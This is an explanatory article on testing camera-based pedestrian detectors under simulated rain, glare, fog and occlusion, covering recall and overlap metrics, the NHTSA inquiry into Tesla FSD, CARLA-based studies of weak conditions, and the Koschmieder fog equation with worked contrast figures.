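# Evaluating pedestrian detection under simulated rain, glare and fog

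## What pedestrian detectors do and what a weather sweep measures

A pedestrian detector finds people in camera images. It is usually a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds and gives each box a confidence score. In road vehicles, its main purpose is to warn the braking system early enough to avoid hitting someone. Carmakers use pedestrian detectors in emergency braking, driver-assistance software and driverless taxis, sometimes with cameras alone and sometimes alongside radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

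Detectors do well when a person is in plain view on an overcast, dry day. They do worse when something hides part of the person, when the person's coat is about as bright as the background, or when rain, fog or low sun degrades the image. An environmental sweep measures how much worse. Engineers build one driving scene in a simulator and keep it fixed while they change the weather, light and amount of occlusion in planned steps until the detector stops finding the pedestrian.

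### From image to boxes

The detector receives a camera image as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for each of perhaps two million pixels. In the most common designs, the network passes small filters over this grid, and each filter gives a large value wherever a certain local pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. Further layers of filters combine these results to detect larger patterns, such as a leg or the outline of a head and shoulders. For thousands of positions and sizes, the network then computes four numbers that define a box, along with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the box's contents match a person. Many of these boxes land on the same pedestrian, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that cover nearly the same area. Some newer designs are trained to give one box per person and skip the clean-up.

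People draw boxes around pedestrians in many thousands of photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the network's filters until its boxes come close to theirs. If most of those photographs show clear weather, the filters come to depend on contrast that fog takes away, and scores tend to fall as the fog thickens. The score is also not strictly a probability. Boxes that score 0.8 may be right eight times in ten on clear days, but training does not guarantee the same rate in fog.

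Engineers normally decide whether a detector's box is correct by measuring its overlap with the true box. Overlap, also called intersection over union or IoU, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 30 × 90 = 2,700 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300, which gives an overlap of 0.51. That counts as a hit under the common requirement of 0.5, but it would be a miss if the detector's box were one pixel further right.

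Suppose a batch of clear images contains ten pedestrians and the confidence threshold is 0.5, so the software discards every box with a lower score. Eight of the pedestrians have a remaining box that overlaps them well enough to count as a match. Recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, is then 0.8, and the miss rate is 0.2. Another remaining box is on a litter bin, which makes it a false alarm because it matches no pedestrian.

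If adding fog to the same images lowers three of the eight good scores from about 0.6 to 0.4, recall falls to 0.5, even though the network still puts all eight boxes in the right places. An engineer could recover the three people by lowering the threshold to 0.35, but the detector would then also report a signpost and a shadow that scored 0.4, and each false alarm could cause an unnecessary emergency stop. A recall figure therefore means little without the threshold and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

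### Why a good average hides bad weather

Developers usually report results on a test set, a collection of labelled images that they kept out of training. If a test set contains 9,800 pedestrians in clear weather and 200 in fog, a detector with a recall of 0.90 in clear weather and 0.30 in fog has an overall recall of 0.888. Its overall recall would be 0.882 if it found nobody in fog, and 0.90 if it did as well in fog as in clear weather. That difference is less than two percentage points, about what an unrelated change to the training might produce.

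In *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles*, Cao and Ramezani (2022) noted that there were few labelled driving images in rough weather and none in storms or blizzards, partly because collecting them endangers the test cars. KITTI, a standard driving dataset, had no validation images in varied weather, so they used the Waymo open dataset to test in rain and at sunset.

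Scoring foggy images separately helps only somewhat, because they also differ from the clear ones in street, time of day and the people shown. A lower score could come from the fog or from any of these differences. Annotators also do not draw boxes around pedestrians they cannot make out in thick fog, so the evaluation cannot count those pedestrians as missed.

### The NHTSA investigation

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software performs in poor visibility. FSD partly automates driving, relies on cameras alone and requires a supervising driver. The document that opened the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covers four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one of them the car struck and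 killed a pedestrian.

The agency raised the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Electrek (2026), that is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's file for the new stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, with six more recent incidents still to be analysed. It lists seven of the nine crashes by report number, without places or narratives, and gives a date only for the fatal one, 28 November 2023. The agency found that in the crashes under review, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later software update might have affected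 three of the nine crashes.

The alleged defect concerns whether the software detects that its cameras have degraded and warns the driver in time, which is a narrower question than whether the car misses pedestrians in fog. The public files don't show what the detector returned in the seconds before the pedestrian's death. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the severity of each condition, for example as visibility range or fog density. It also asked for counts of false positives and false negatives, and for any trade-off between them after Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking. Ordinary rain mostly falls outside the inquiry, because the letter defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle "cannot clear",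 and a footnote adds that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, but not for the one about detection distances. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a recall or of the case closing.

### One street, four conditions

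Roughly, an environmental sweep measures how detection distance changes with the severity of rain, glare or fog, first one condition at a time and then several together. Suppose a car is travelling along an ordinary street at 30 mph (48 km/h, or 13.4 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus shelter into its path. In dashcam footage of accidents, Cao and Ramezani noticed that the number of visible pixels jumps when a road user suddenly emerges, and that early, steady detection from frame to frame is then crucial.

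A rough calculation shows how early the detector must find a pedestrian. Assume the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), starts braking half a second after detection, and decelerates at 7 m/s² on a dry road. It covers 6.7 metres before the brakes act and 12.8 while they do, so it needs just under 20 metres to stop. If the pedestrian comes into view 30 metres away, the car can travel a little over 10 metres before the detector must find them, which gives it about 23 frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. On a wet road with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs nearly 25 metres to stop, which leaves about 12 frames, roughly half as many, even if the rain doesn't degrade the image.

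The sweep changes four things in this scene:

- the rainfall intensity, in millimetres per hour
- the position of the sun
- the density of the fog
- the occlusion ratio, which is the share of the pedestrian's image area that the shelter covers

A fog sweep varies the fog density and keeps the pedestrian's coat and walking pace, the camera and the road the same. If the detector finds the pedestrian at one fog density and misses them at the next, the fog is therefore responsible. The failure boundary, the parameter values at which detection stops meeting its requirement, lies between those two settings.

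Unlike a test-set score, the result of a weather sweep applies to a particular scene and does not show how often such fog occurs. With a single pedestrian in view, each frame yields only "found" or "missed", so measuring recall at a given setting requires repeated runs with different people, clothes and starting positions. Without those repeats, a sweep may only show the fog density at which a detector misses one pedestrian in a grey coat.

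### Three ways to make the weather

Real weather gives the most faithful conditions, but engineers can't schedule rain of 20 mm an hour or repeat it the next day. Few people would volunteer to step out from behind the shelter, either. Engineers therefore create the weather by rendering the whole scene in a simulator, adding weather to existing pictures, or spraying water and fog in front of a real camera.

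Full simulation gives the most control. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a video-game engine, let Cao and Ramezani set the sun's position, the cloud cover, the rain and the puddles on the road, and the camera images included the resulting shadows, reflections and lens flare. Because the engine has the position of every object, it can also supply the true box around a pedestrian whom no human labeller could see. However, Cao and Ramezani's tool labelled an object only if more than two corners of its surrounding box were unobstructed and the object was more than 25 pixels tall. In a sweep of occlusion, a rule like that would leave the hardest cases out of the count.

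Once the scene exists, further runs need few extra resources and can go in parallel. The weak point is realism. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and described two ways an unrealistic simulator can mislead engineers. It can hide failures if its conditions are easier than those in the real world, and its own flaws can produce failures that never happen on the road, which engineers then try to fix.

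Image augmentation, which adds weather effects to an existing picture, is cheaper still. The street and the pedestrian are real, and the original bounding boxes remain valid. Fog is fairly easy to add if the distance to each pixel is known, because the software only has to fade distant things more than near ones. Moving the sun is much harder, because the photograph already contains its shadows and most of the picture has to be repainted. Augmentation also leaves the pedestrian in the same place, and a recorded drive does not change when the car brakes. Newer methods use generative networks to repaint the scene more convincingly, but Lambertenghi and colleagues noted that an image remains synthetic even when its appearance was learned from real measurements.

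Artificial weather on a test track or in a chamber puts real water in front of a real lens. It requires a special facility and a dummy in place of the pedestrian, so each run costs far more than a simulated one. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several sites. Jtown offers rain of 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, fog and artificial sunlight, and the CARISSMA rain system reaches about 104 mm/h.

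Control over the rain is looser than those figures suggest. At CARISSMA, nominal settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced measured averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h, so the heaviest fell short by more than a third. Xia and colleagues also cite a lidar test in which a target returned fewer points as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to nozzle changes that altered the size and spread of the drops. Someone looking only at nominal intensity might have concluded that the lidar works better at 120 mm/h than in somewhat lighter rain.

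Full simulation is the only practical choice for the bus shelter, where all four conditions have to change independently and in small steps. The track is better reserved for repeating a few selected runs to see whether a real camera fails where the simulated one did.

### Operating limits and triggering conditions

Whether a failure in the sweep matters depends on the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, as specified by the manufacturer. These include kinds of road, speeds, times of day and weather. A manufacturer might limit a system to city streets, rain up to 10 mm/h and visibility above 200 metres. If the detector then stops detecting the pedestrian when visibility falls to 60 metres, the system should not have been driving in those conditions. It remains an open question whether the system can detect that visibility is below its limit.

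Nothing in that list excludes low sun, however, so missing a pedestrian when the sun is just above the road ahead is a failure inside the domain, in a car with no broken parts. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards such as this one, which arise when everything works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation. Older safety engineering concentrated on faults such as a cut wire or a crashed processor. In the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off unsafe behaviour in a system without such faults. It can be a combination, such as low sun on a wet road, where neither would have caused trouble alone.

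Xia and colleagues treat rainfall both as a component of the operational design domain and as a typical trigger for perception failures. The wider the domain a manufacturer claims, the more potential triggers fall inside it. In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked about several public statements, including a post by chief executive Elon Musk that said "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to someone who had written that the software struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asked whether his statement accurately described the system's design and what the system had demonstrated in testing or on the road.

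## Choosing which weaknesses to test

A driving simulator has dozens of settings, and a sweep over all of them would take too long and explain too little. Engineers make a suspected weakness testable by naming the image property that degrades, the condition that degrades it and the simulator parameter that controls that condition. "The detector is bad in fog" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how thick the fog is, how it changes the image or what result would disprove the claim.

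For the pedestrian at the bus shelter, a fog hypothesis might be that the detector relies on the edge between the pedestrian's coat and the street behind it. As the extinction coefficient (the rate, per metre, at which fog removes light from a line of sight) rises, that edge should fade, and the detector should start to miss the pedestrian at 30 metres while still finding them at 10. If the edge fades and the detector still finds the pedestrian at both distances, it doesn't depend on that edge. If it misses the pedestrian while the edge is still sharp, the fog causes the misses in some other way, perhaps by making the whole picture unlike the training photographs.

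| Condition | Effect on the picture | Property that suffers | Parameter to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Streaks break up outlines; the wet road adds reflections | Edges | Rainfall intensity, in mm/h |
| Glare | Stray sunlight in the lens washes out the area around the sun | Contrast between pedestrian and background | Height and direction of the sun relative to the camera |
| Fog | Light from the pedestrian fades and grey light replaces it | Contrast and edges, more so at a distance | Extinction coefficient, per metre |
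| Occlusion | The shelter covers part of the body | Visible pixels | Occlusion ratio |

Rain is harder to test as a single weakness than the table suggests. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) contains an expert-drawn diagram of what causes missed detections in lidar. In the diagram, weather affects the state of the road and the illumination, which change the reflections in the scene. Reflections cause similar problems for cameras. If an engineer increases rainfall and puddles together and the detector fails, either could be the cause, so the two need separate settings.

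*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) sorts the weaknesses of neural networks into five categories, and rain falls under two of them. Changes of weather and light come under lack of generalisation, meaning that a network does worse on images unlike its training data. Raindrops on the sensor come under lack of robustness, along with dust and smashed insects. Rain in the street and drops on the lens therefore need separate hypotheses, and training on more images of wet streets may do little about the drops. The other three categories are lack of explainability, lack of plausibility (such as pedestrians of impossible size) and lack of efficiency, and a weather sweep reveals little about most of these.

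In the same scheme, a weakness stays latent until particular inputs trigger an error, such as a missed pedestrian. The error becomes a failure only if it makes the vehicle as a whole behave incorrectly. A sweep of the detector alone counts errors, some of which may not lead to failures. For example, missing a pedestrian in a single frame at 30 metres may have no effect on braking.

When a pedestrian is partly hidden, it matters what hides them and which part of the body is hidden. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates occluded pedestrians into those behind objects, those behind other people, and those behind both. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when joints in the lower body were hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A low solid panel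 might therefore reduce detection more than a pillar that covers the same share of the pedestrian. A simulator can compute that share from the pedestrian's full and visible outlines.

The hypothesis also needs a range of conditions. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automated braking system in the CARLA simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction. The car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right and in some bad weather. They counted a failure against the system only if the conditions were physically plausible and inside the intended operating domain, and they took failures in extreme fog as a sign that the domain had been defined too loosely. A sweep can still go past the domain's limit, since the point where the system starts to fail may lie beyond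 it.

### Twenty-one factors and six detectors

For years, researchers studied factors such as fog, distance or crowding one at a time. *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) compared 21 such factors in a single set-up, 17 from earlier work and four new ones. Some factors come from pixel brightness, some from the pedestrian's geometry, and others, such as fog intensity, from labels supplied with the image.

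To compute edge strength, they convert the image to greyscale and apply a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel horizontally (dx) and vertically (dy). The strength at a pixel is √(dx² + dy²), and the factor is the average strength over the image divided by 255. Boundary edge strength, one of their new factors, is the same average taken only in a thin band around the pedestrian's outline. It is low when someone in a black jacket stands in front of a dark building. Contrast is the standard deviation of the grey values in the pedestrian's box divided by 128. For visible pixels, they count the pixels that belong to the person.

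The six detectors were Faster R-CNN, FCOS, RetinaNet, SSD300, Mask R-CNN, which also traces outlines, and Keypoint R-CNN, which also locates joints. All six were first trained on more than 200,000 synthetic images made for KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe AI for driving. Five were then trained further on 3,500 real photographs from German cities, taken from the CityPersons dataset. Keypoint R-CNN was not, since it needs joint labels, which CityPersons lacks. Because the five retrained detectors started from the versions trained on synthetic images, agreement between the two sets of detectors is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been trained separately.

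Bayzidi and colleagues counted only pedestrians within 50 metres, because the synthetic streets contained many distant pedestrians and distance was already a known problem that could have obscured the others. For factors that describe a single pedestrian, they measured recall, since a false alarm doesn't correspond to any pedestrian. For factors that describe a whole image, they also used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.

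They kept nine factors as real weaknesses: occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, fog intensity, road wetness, and the edge strength of the image, the background and the pedestrian's boundary. Occlusion had the strongest effect. They did not keep lens flare, time of day or, more surprisingly, contrast. One likely reason is that the spread of grey values in a box doesn't show whether the person stands out from the street. A striped shirt gives a large spread even if the rest of the body blends into a wall. Boundary edge strength is probably the better measure for the fog and glare hypotheses.

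Bayzidi and colleagues could study fog and wetness only in rendered images, because CityPersons, their set of real photographs, has no weather labels. Occlusion showed up in both datasets, but the real photographs came without occlusion ratios. The team estimated these with a formula fitted to synthetic pedestrians, which was off by an average of 9.6 percentage points when tested on other synthetic pedestrians.

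### A real weakness or too little training data

A detector may miss people in a certain condition only because its training set held few examples of it. To separate such cases from real weaknesses, Bayzidi and colleagues plotted recall against each factor's value, over a histogram of how often each value occurred in training. They kept a factor only if performance changed with it and the change did not follow the histogram. Scarcity is a poor explanation for a drop in recall where training examples are plentiful.

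*Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), co-author Alen Smajić's master's thesis, goes through these plots one by one. Detection falls by half on both datasets when boundary edge strength is between 0 and 0.1, which is a clear case of a real weakness because many training pedestrians lie in that range. Performance also fell at three of the four lens flare levels in the plot, but there were too few flare images to draw a conclusion.

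The thesis keeps 16 factors where the paper keeps nine, and time of day is one of the additions. Low sun lowered performance by 10% and wet roads by almost 10%, compared with more than 50% for the heaviest fog. The team judged the plots partly by eye and set no numerical threshold, which helps explain why the two lists differ. The thesis keeps the proportions of the bounding box as a factor, although it attributes part of that effect to a lack of training data. It also adds the type of sky. The detectors did worst under a clear sky, which led Smajić to suspect that something else in the images varied with the sky.

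So it would be a mistake to drop glare from the bus shelter sweep because of the 2022 paper. Bayzidi and colleagues advised against rejecting the other factors before adding training examples and testing again. The rule is useful mainly for choosing a remedy. If scarce training data is the cause, adding glare images should help, but the car will still miss the pedestrian until someone adds them. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also provides some evidence from CARLA that fog density and the sun's altitude affect detection more than the other weather settings, although its case studies concern stop signs and its low sun meant poor light rather than glare.

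Results from real photographs can look much milder than the thesis's 50% for fog. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained on clear daytime images typically performed less than 15% worse on pedestrians in fog and snow, with larger losses in rain and the largest at night. "Fog" may mean very different densities in the two studies. Rain labels are also imprecise about intensity. According to *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), the rain label in nuScenes, a large driving dataset, has very little effect on detection, which suggests that the dataset contains only light rain.

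### Searching for weak subgroups

Looking at one factor at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when two combine, such as failing to detect a person who wears a dark coat and is half out of view. Subgroup search, also called slice discovery, looks for such weaknesses by comparing miss rates across many groups of test images. Most of these methods suit image classifiers, which use the whole image. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that they fit object detection poorly, because detection depends on the object and its immediate surroundings.

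In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) cut each pedestrian out of the image and discarded the small ones. Neither people nor software can reliably label a tiny, blurred figure, and small pedestrians are usually far away and less urgent to detect. Size also affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the search for weaknesses. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, then labelled each remaining pedestrian by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. The search program SliceLine checked every attribute and pair of attributes and ranked the resulting groups by error rate and group size.

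CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually shrink the differences between groups. Suppose that 70% of the pedestrians it labels as wearing dark coats really wear them, and that it is right about 90% of those it labels as not wearing them. The detector misses 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. If its misses don't depend on CLIP's mistakes, the true miss rate for dark coats is

(0.30 × 0.9 − 0.15 × 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.375.

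A fifth of the problem had not shown up in the labels. To estimate CLIP's accuracy, the team checked 60 images per attribute by hand. They also tried the correction on celebrity photographs with known labels, where a classifier often failed to recognise people in hats as people. For women in hats, the raw labels gave an error rate of 0.38, and the correction raised it to 0.61, closer to the true rate of 0.69. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, giving 0.69 when the true rate was 0.51.

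On BDD100k, a set of American driving images, the worst of the five top-ranked groups held 14% of the pedestrians. Faster R-CNN missed an estimated 22% of the pedestrians in that group, about 16 percentage points more than its average miss rate. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the weak groups there and in Cityscapes, the collection on which CityPersons is based. CLIP labelled no weather attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds weaknesses only in attributes that someone chose beforehand, so other weaknesses may surface only when a car fails on a real road.

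The search also depends on what the test set contains. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged 1,000 frames from a real driving dataset by risky condition and found glare in only three and night in two. He weighted each condition by how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how likely people are to trust the system too much. He then picked the 200 frames with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5% had a missed pedestrian in a tagged condition, compared with 34% of frames in a random sample.

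That jump is less impressive than it sounds because only 366 of the 1,000 frames had a tag, so a random sample could not be expected to score much above 37%. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the chosen frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). One possible reason is that several tags relied on the detector having already found somebody. None of the 200 frames contained glare. Hüger's weights can help an engineer decide that glare is worth testing, but the images will have to come from another source, most obviously a simulator.

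### When distance looks like weather

Suppose a developer compares 1,000 pedestrians photographed on clear days in narrow streets with 1,000 photographed in light mist on a wide main road. The detector finds 95% of pedestrians within 20 metres and 60% of those farther away, and the mist changes neither figure. If 800 of the clear-day pedestrians are within 20 metres, recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If only 300 of the pedestrians in mist are that close, recall is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705. Distance accounts for the whole difference of 17.5 percentage points. It is a confounder because it affects detection and differs between the two weather conditions.

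Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose thick fog lowers recall to 0.90 for near pedestrians and 0.40 for distant ones, but annotators can hardly see the distant ones and label only 50 of them, along with 950 near ones. Overall recall is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875, almost the same as on the clear day.

The usual remedy is to compare pedestrians within the same distance band. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) does this for a score meant to recognise when a pedestrian is partly hidden. In the KITTI driving dataset, occluded pedestrians are 16.9 metres away on average and the others 13.2, so a score that only tracked distance would seem better at detecting occlusion than it is. Within each band, distance identified heavily occluded pedestrians at close to chance level (0.46 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the score stayed at 0.89 or above. However, the band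 from 5 to 10 metres contained only ten heavily occluded pedestrians, and also matching clothing and time of day would soon leave none to compare.

### Matching simulated pedestrians

Simulation makes closer matching possible. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) used 24,424 appearances of pedestrians in CARLA to test whether a network did badly on certain figures because of how they looked or because of where they stood. They paired each appearance of one figure with the most similar appearance of another, judged by distance, visible share, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. They scaled these properties to a range of 0 to 1 and dropped any pair more than 0.2 apart overall. The remaining pairs approximate a counterfactual comparison, which shows what would have happened if only the figure had changed.

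Pedestrian figures 9 and 23 in CARLA's catalogue had the lowest scores. Before matching, figure 9 trailed the four best figures by 0.16 to 0.18 in average overlap. After matching, the gap was between −0.03 and 0.05, so the figure itself accounted for little of the original difference. Figure 23 trailed by 0.18 to 0.20 before matching and by 0.22 to 0.24 after it, which suggests that something about its appearance lowered its score. It also had about half as many training examples as the best figure, so under Bayzidi's rule, scarce data could still be the cause. The 2023 paper therefore suggests generating more images of figure 23 and says that more images of figure 9 would probably achieve little.

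The network in this test labels individual pixels rather than drawing boxes. The comparison also left out every pedestrian with zero overlap, meaning those the network missed completely, who are the most important for a braking system to detect. The principle still applies to weather. If the car follows the same path in every run, the bus shelter sweep needs no matching procedure, because only the fog changes.

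### Body size, skin tone and fog in CARLA

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested whether the detector DETR performs equally well on all pedestrians. On a large set of real photographs, it did better on people with lighter skin. After they removed every photograph that mixed people of different skin tones, it did better on people with darker skin on most measures. They suspected that the number of people in each picture was confounding the comparison, and turned to the CARLA driving simulator.

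In one study, researchers filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and set the fog to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, collecting about 1,000 images per run. The ten pedestrian types differed in gender, body size and skin tone. The detector did worse on small pedestrians (children), while gender and skin tone made little difference. The skin-tone result is based on one simulated person per tone, with only the face and hands uncovered.

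The largest gap in average recall between body sizes shrank from 9.5 percentage points in clear air to 3.2 at 75% fog, then rose to 5.0 at full fog. Recall fell for everyone, which leaves less room for a gap, so the smaller gap doesn't make the detector fairer in any useful sense. For the bus shelter, this means a sweep with only an adult figure could set the failure boundary at a fog density that is unsafe for a child.

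Pathiraja and colleagues also report that the detector's confidence no longer differed by body size when pedestrians were close to the car. However, they appear to have sorted pedestrians into near and far by the area of their bounding boxes. A child has a smaller box than an adult at the same distance, so some children in the "far" group may have been fairly close. Using the true distance, which is available in a simulator, would have avoided this problem.

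All of this concerns one detector. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes how to check whether a limit is specific to one detector by running several on the same labelled scenes and measuring how often predictions based on one detector's limits are wrong for another.

CARLA has faults too. When Pathiraja and colleagues raised the cloudiness, the sky became darker but the overall light level rose. An engineer who used that setting to test pedestrian detection in dull light would be testing it in brighter light, and would notice only by measuring the brightness of the images.

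## Setting fog and rain in physical units

A result such as "the detector missed the pedestrian at 60% fog" applies only to one simulator, because the percentage depends on that simulator's internal constants. If the fog is given in metres of visibility, an engineer can compare the result with a weather station's readings or with the visibility limit in an operational design domain. Physical units work fairly well for fog, because one equation covers most of its effect on an image. They work badly for rain, which degrades the image in several ways at once, most of which a rate in millimetres per hour does not specify.

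### The fog equation

Droplets between the pedestrian and the camera block or deflect some of the light coming from the pedestrian. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which adds a grey haze to the image.

The loss of light works like a repeated percentage. With an extinction coefficient β of 0.03 per metre, the first metre of fog removes about 3% of the light, the second removes 3% of the remainder, and so on. After d metres the remaining share, or transmission, is

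t = exp(−βd).

For the veil, let A be the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. A thin slice of fog at distance s, with thickness ds, sends light of brightness βA·ds towards the camera, and the fog in front of the slice lets a share exp(−βs) of that through. Adding up all the slices between the camera and the pedestrian gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), which is A(1 − t). If a pixel would have brightness J in clear air, its brightness in fog is therefore

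I = J·t + A(1 − t).

This is Koschmieder's law. Two surfaces at the same distance have the same veil in front of them, so the veil cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other, and the difference between them shrinks from J₁ − J₂ to (J₁ − J₂)·t. Meteorological visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so exp(−βV) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives βV = ln 20, or

V ≈ 3.0/β.

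Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the shelter panel next to it 110, and the fog 200. The car is 30 metres away. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 and the transmission is t = exp(−0.9) = 0.41. The coat brightens to 143 and the panel to 163, so the difference between them drops from 50 levels to 20, about 41% of the original contrast. At a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06 and t = exp(−1.8) = 0.17, which leaves only about 8 levels. Halving the visibility squares the transmission, so the contrast here falls by more than half.

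The 41% holds when the background is as far away as the pedestrian, or when there is only fog behind them. A more distant background is seen through more fog. If the coat is seen against a wall 60 metres from the car instead of the shelter panel, fog with 100 metres' visibility brightens the wall from 110 to 185. The wall then differs from the coat by 42 levels, not much below the original 50. Against a doorway at 60 metres that is as dark as the coat, the contrast rises from zero to 34 levels. Two scenes with identical fog can therefore be very different tests, so the distance to the background belongs in the record of each run.

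A detector may miss a pedestrian 100 metres away when visibility is 100 metres. In *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training*, von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann describe visibility as the distance at which a human can tell a black object from the sky, with the eye's contrast threshold usually assumed to be 5%. A grey coat starts with less contrast than that black object, and a detector may need more than 5%. If it needs a quarter of the clear-air contrast, it finds the pedestrian at 0.46 times the visibility. The car at the bus shelter needs 19.5 metres to stop on a dry road, so the failure boundary would lie at a visibility of about 42 metres, or about 53 metres on a wet road. A real detector won't have such a sharp threshold, partly because the pedestrian grows in the image as the car approaches, but this calculation gives an engineer a first guess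 at where to put the steps.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes uniform fog, but real fog drifts in patches. A dense patch between the car and the shelter can hide the pedestrian even when the average visibility along the street looks acceptable. A simulator can handle this by letting β vary and summing it along each line of sight, but this requires choosing many more settings.

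Headlamps are a bigger omission. A is a single brightness for the whole veil, which is reasonable under a grey sky. At night, much of the veil comes from the car's own headlamps lighting up droplets just in front of the camera. That glow is strongest close to the car and has its own shape in the image, so applying a daytime fog equation to a night scene probably makes the pedestrian too easy to find.

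The equation also keeps edges sharp. In real fog, some light changes direction slightly and lands a few pixels from where it should, which blurs outlines. If the detector relies on the edge of the pedestrian's coat, as hypothesized, simulated fog may therefore be too easy a test, because it reduces the edge's contrast without blurring it.

Colour matters less. Fog affects each wavelength differently, so von Bernuth and colleagues compute separate extinction coefficients for red, green and blue from the size and number of the droplets. When the droplets are much larger than the wavelength of light, the three coefficients are nearly equal, so thick fog looks grey.

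Errors in distance matter more. At 50 metres' visibility, a one-metre error in d changes the transmission by 6%, and von Bernuth and colleagues found that even tiny faults in a photograph's depth map left obvious bright or dark spots in the simulated fog. A simulator avoids this problem because it can output the distance of each pixel, as CARLA's depth camera does according to its *Sensors reference*.

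None of this establishes that the result looks like real fog. von Bernuth and colleagues photographed real fog at various densities but couldn't match it to clear pictures of the same scenes, because white balance, lighting and time of day would all have had to agree. When they increased simulated fog and snow together on 468 photographs from KITTI, a detector's average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one score, fell from 70.5% to 3.7%. It is still unknown how much of that loss would occur in real fog of the same visibility.

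### FogDrive's three densities

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used the equation to build a dataset of 666 short CARLA scenes, with 132,996 frames in all. Each frame comes in a clear version and three foggy ones with identical traffic. They chose extinction coefficients of 0.018, 0.030 and 0.060 per metre and converted them to visibility with V = ln 20/β, giving roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. The simulator rendered a clear image and a depth image, and separate software, rather than CARLA's own fog setting, then faded each pixel according to its distance.

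They also trained a YOLOv8 detector on clear images and tested it at each fog density, then trained another on images at each density. The table lists the detectors' scores for vehicles beside the remaining contrast of the pedestrian at the bus shelter, calculated from the fog equation.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 30 m | Contrast left at 20 m | Vehicles: detector trained on clear images | Vehicles: detector trained on that fog |
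|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | – |
| 165 m | 58% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 100 m | 41% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 50 m | 17% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.65 |

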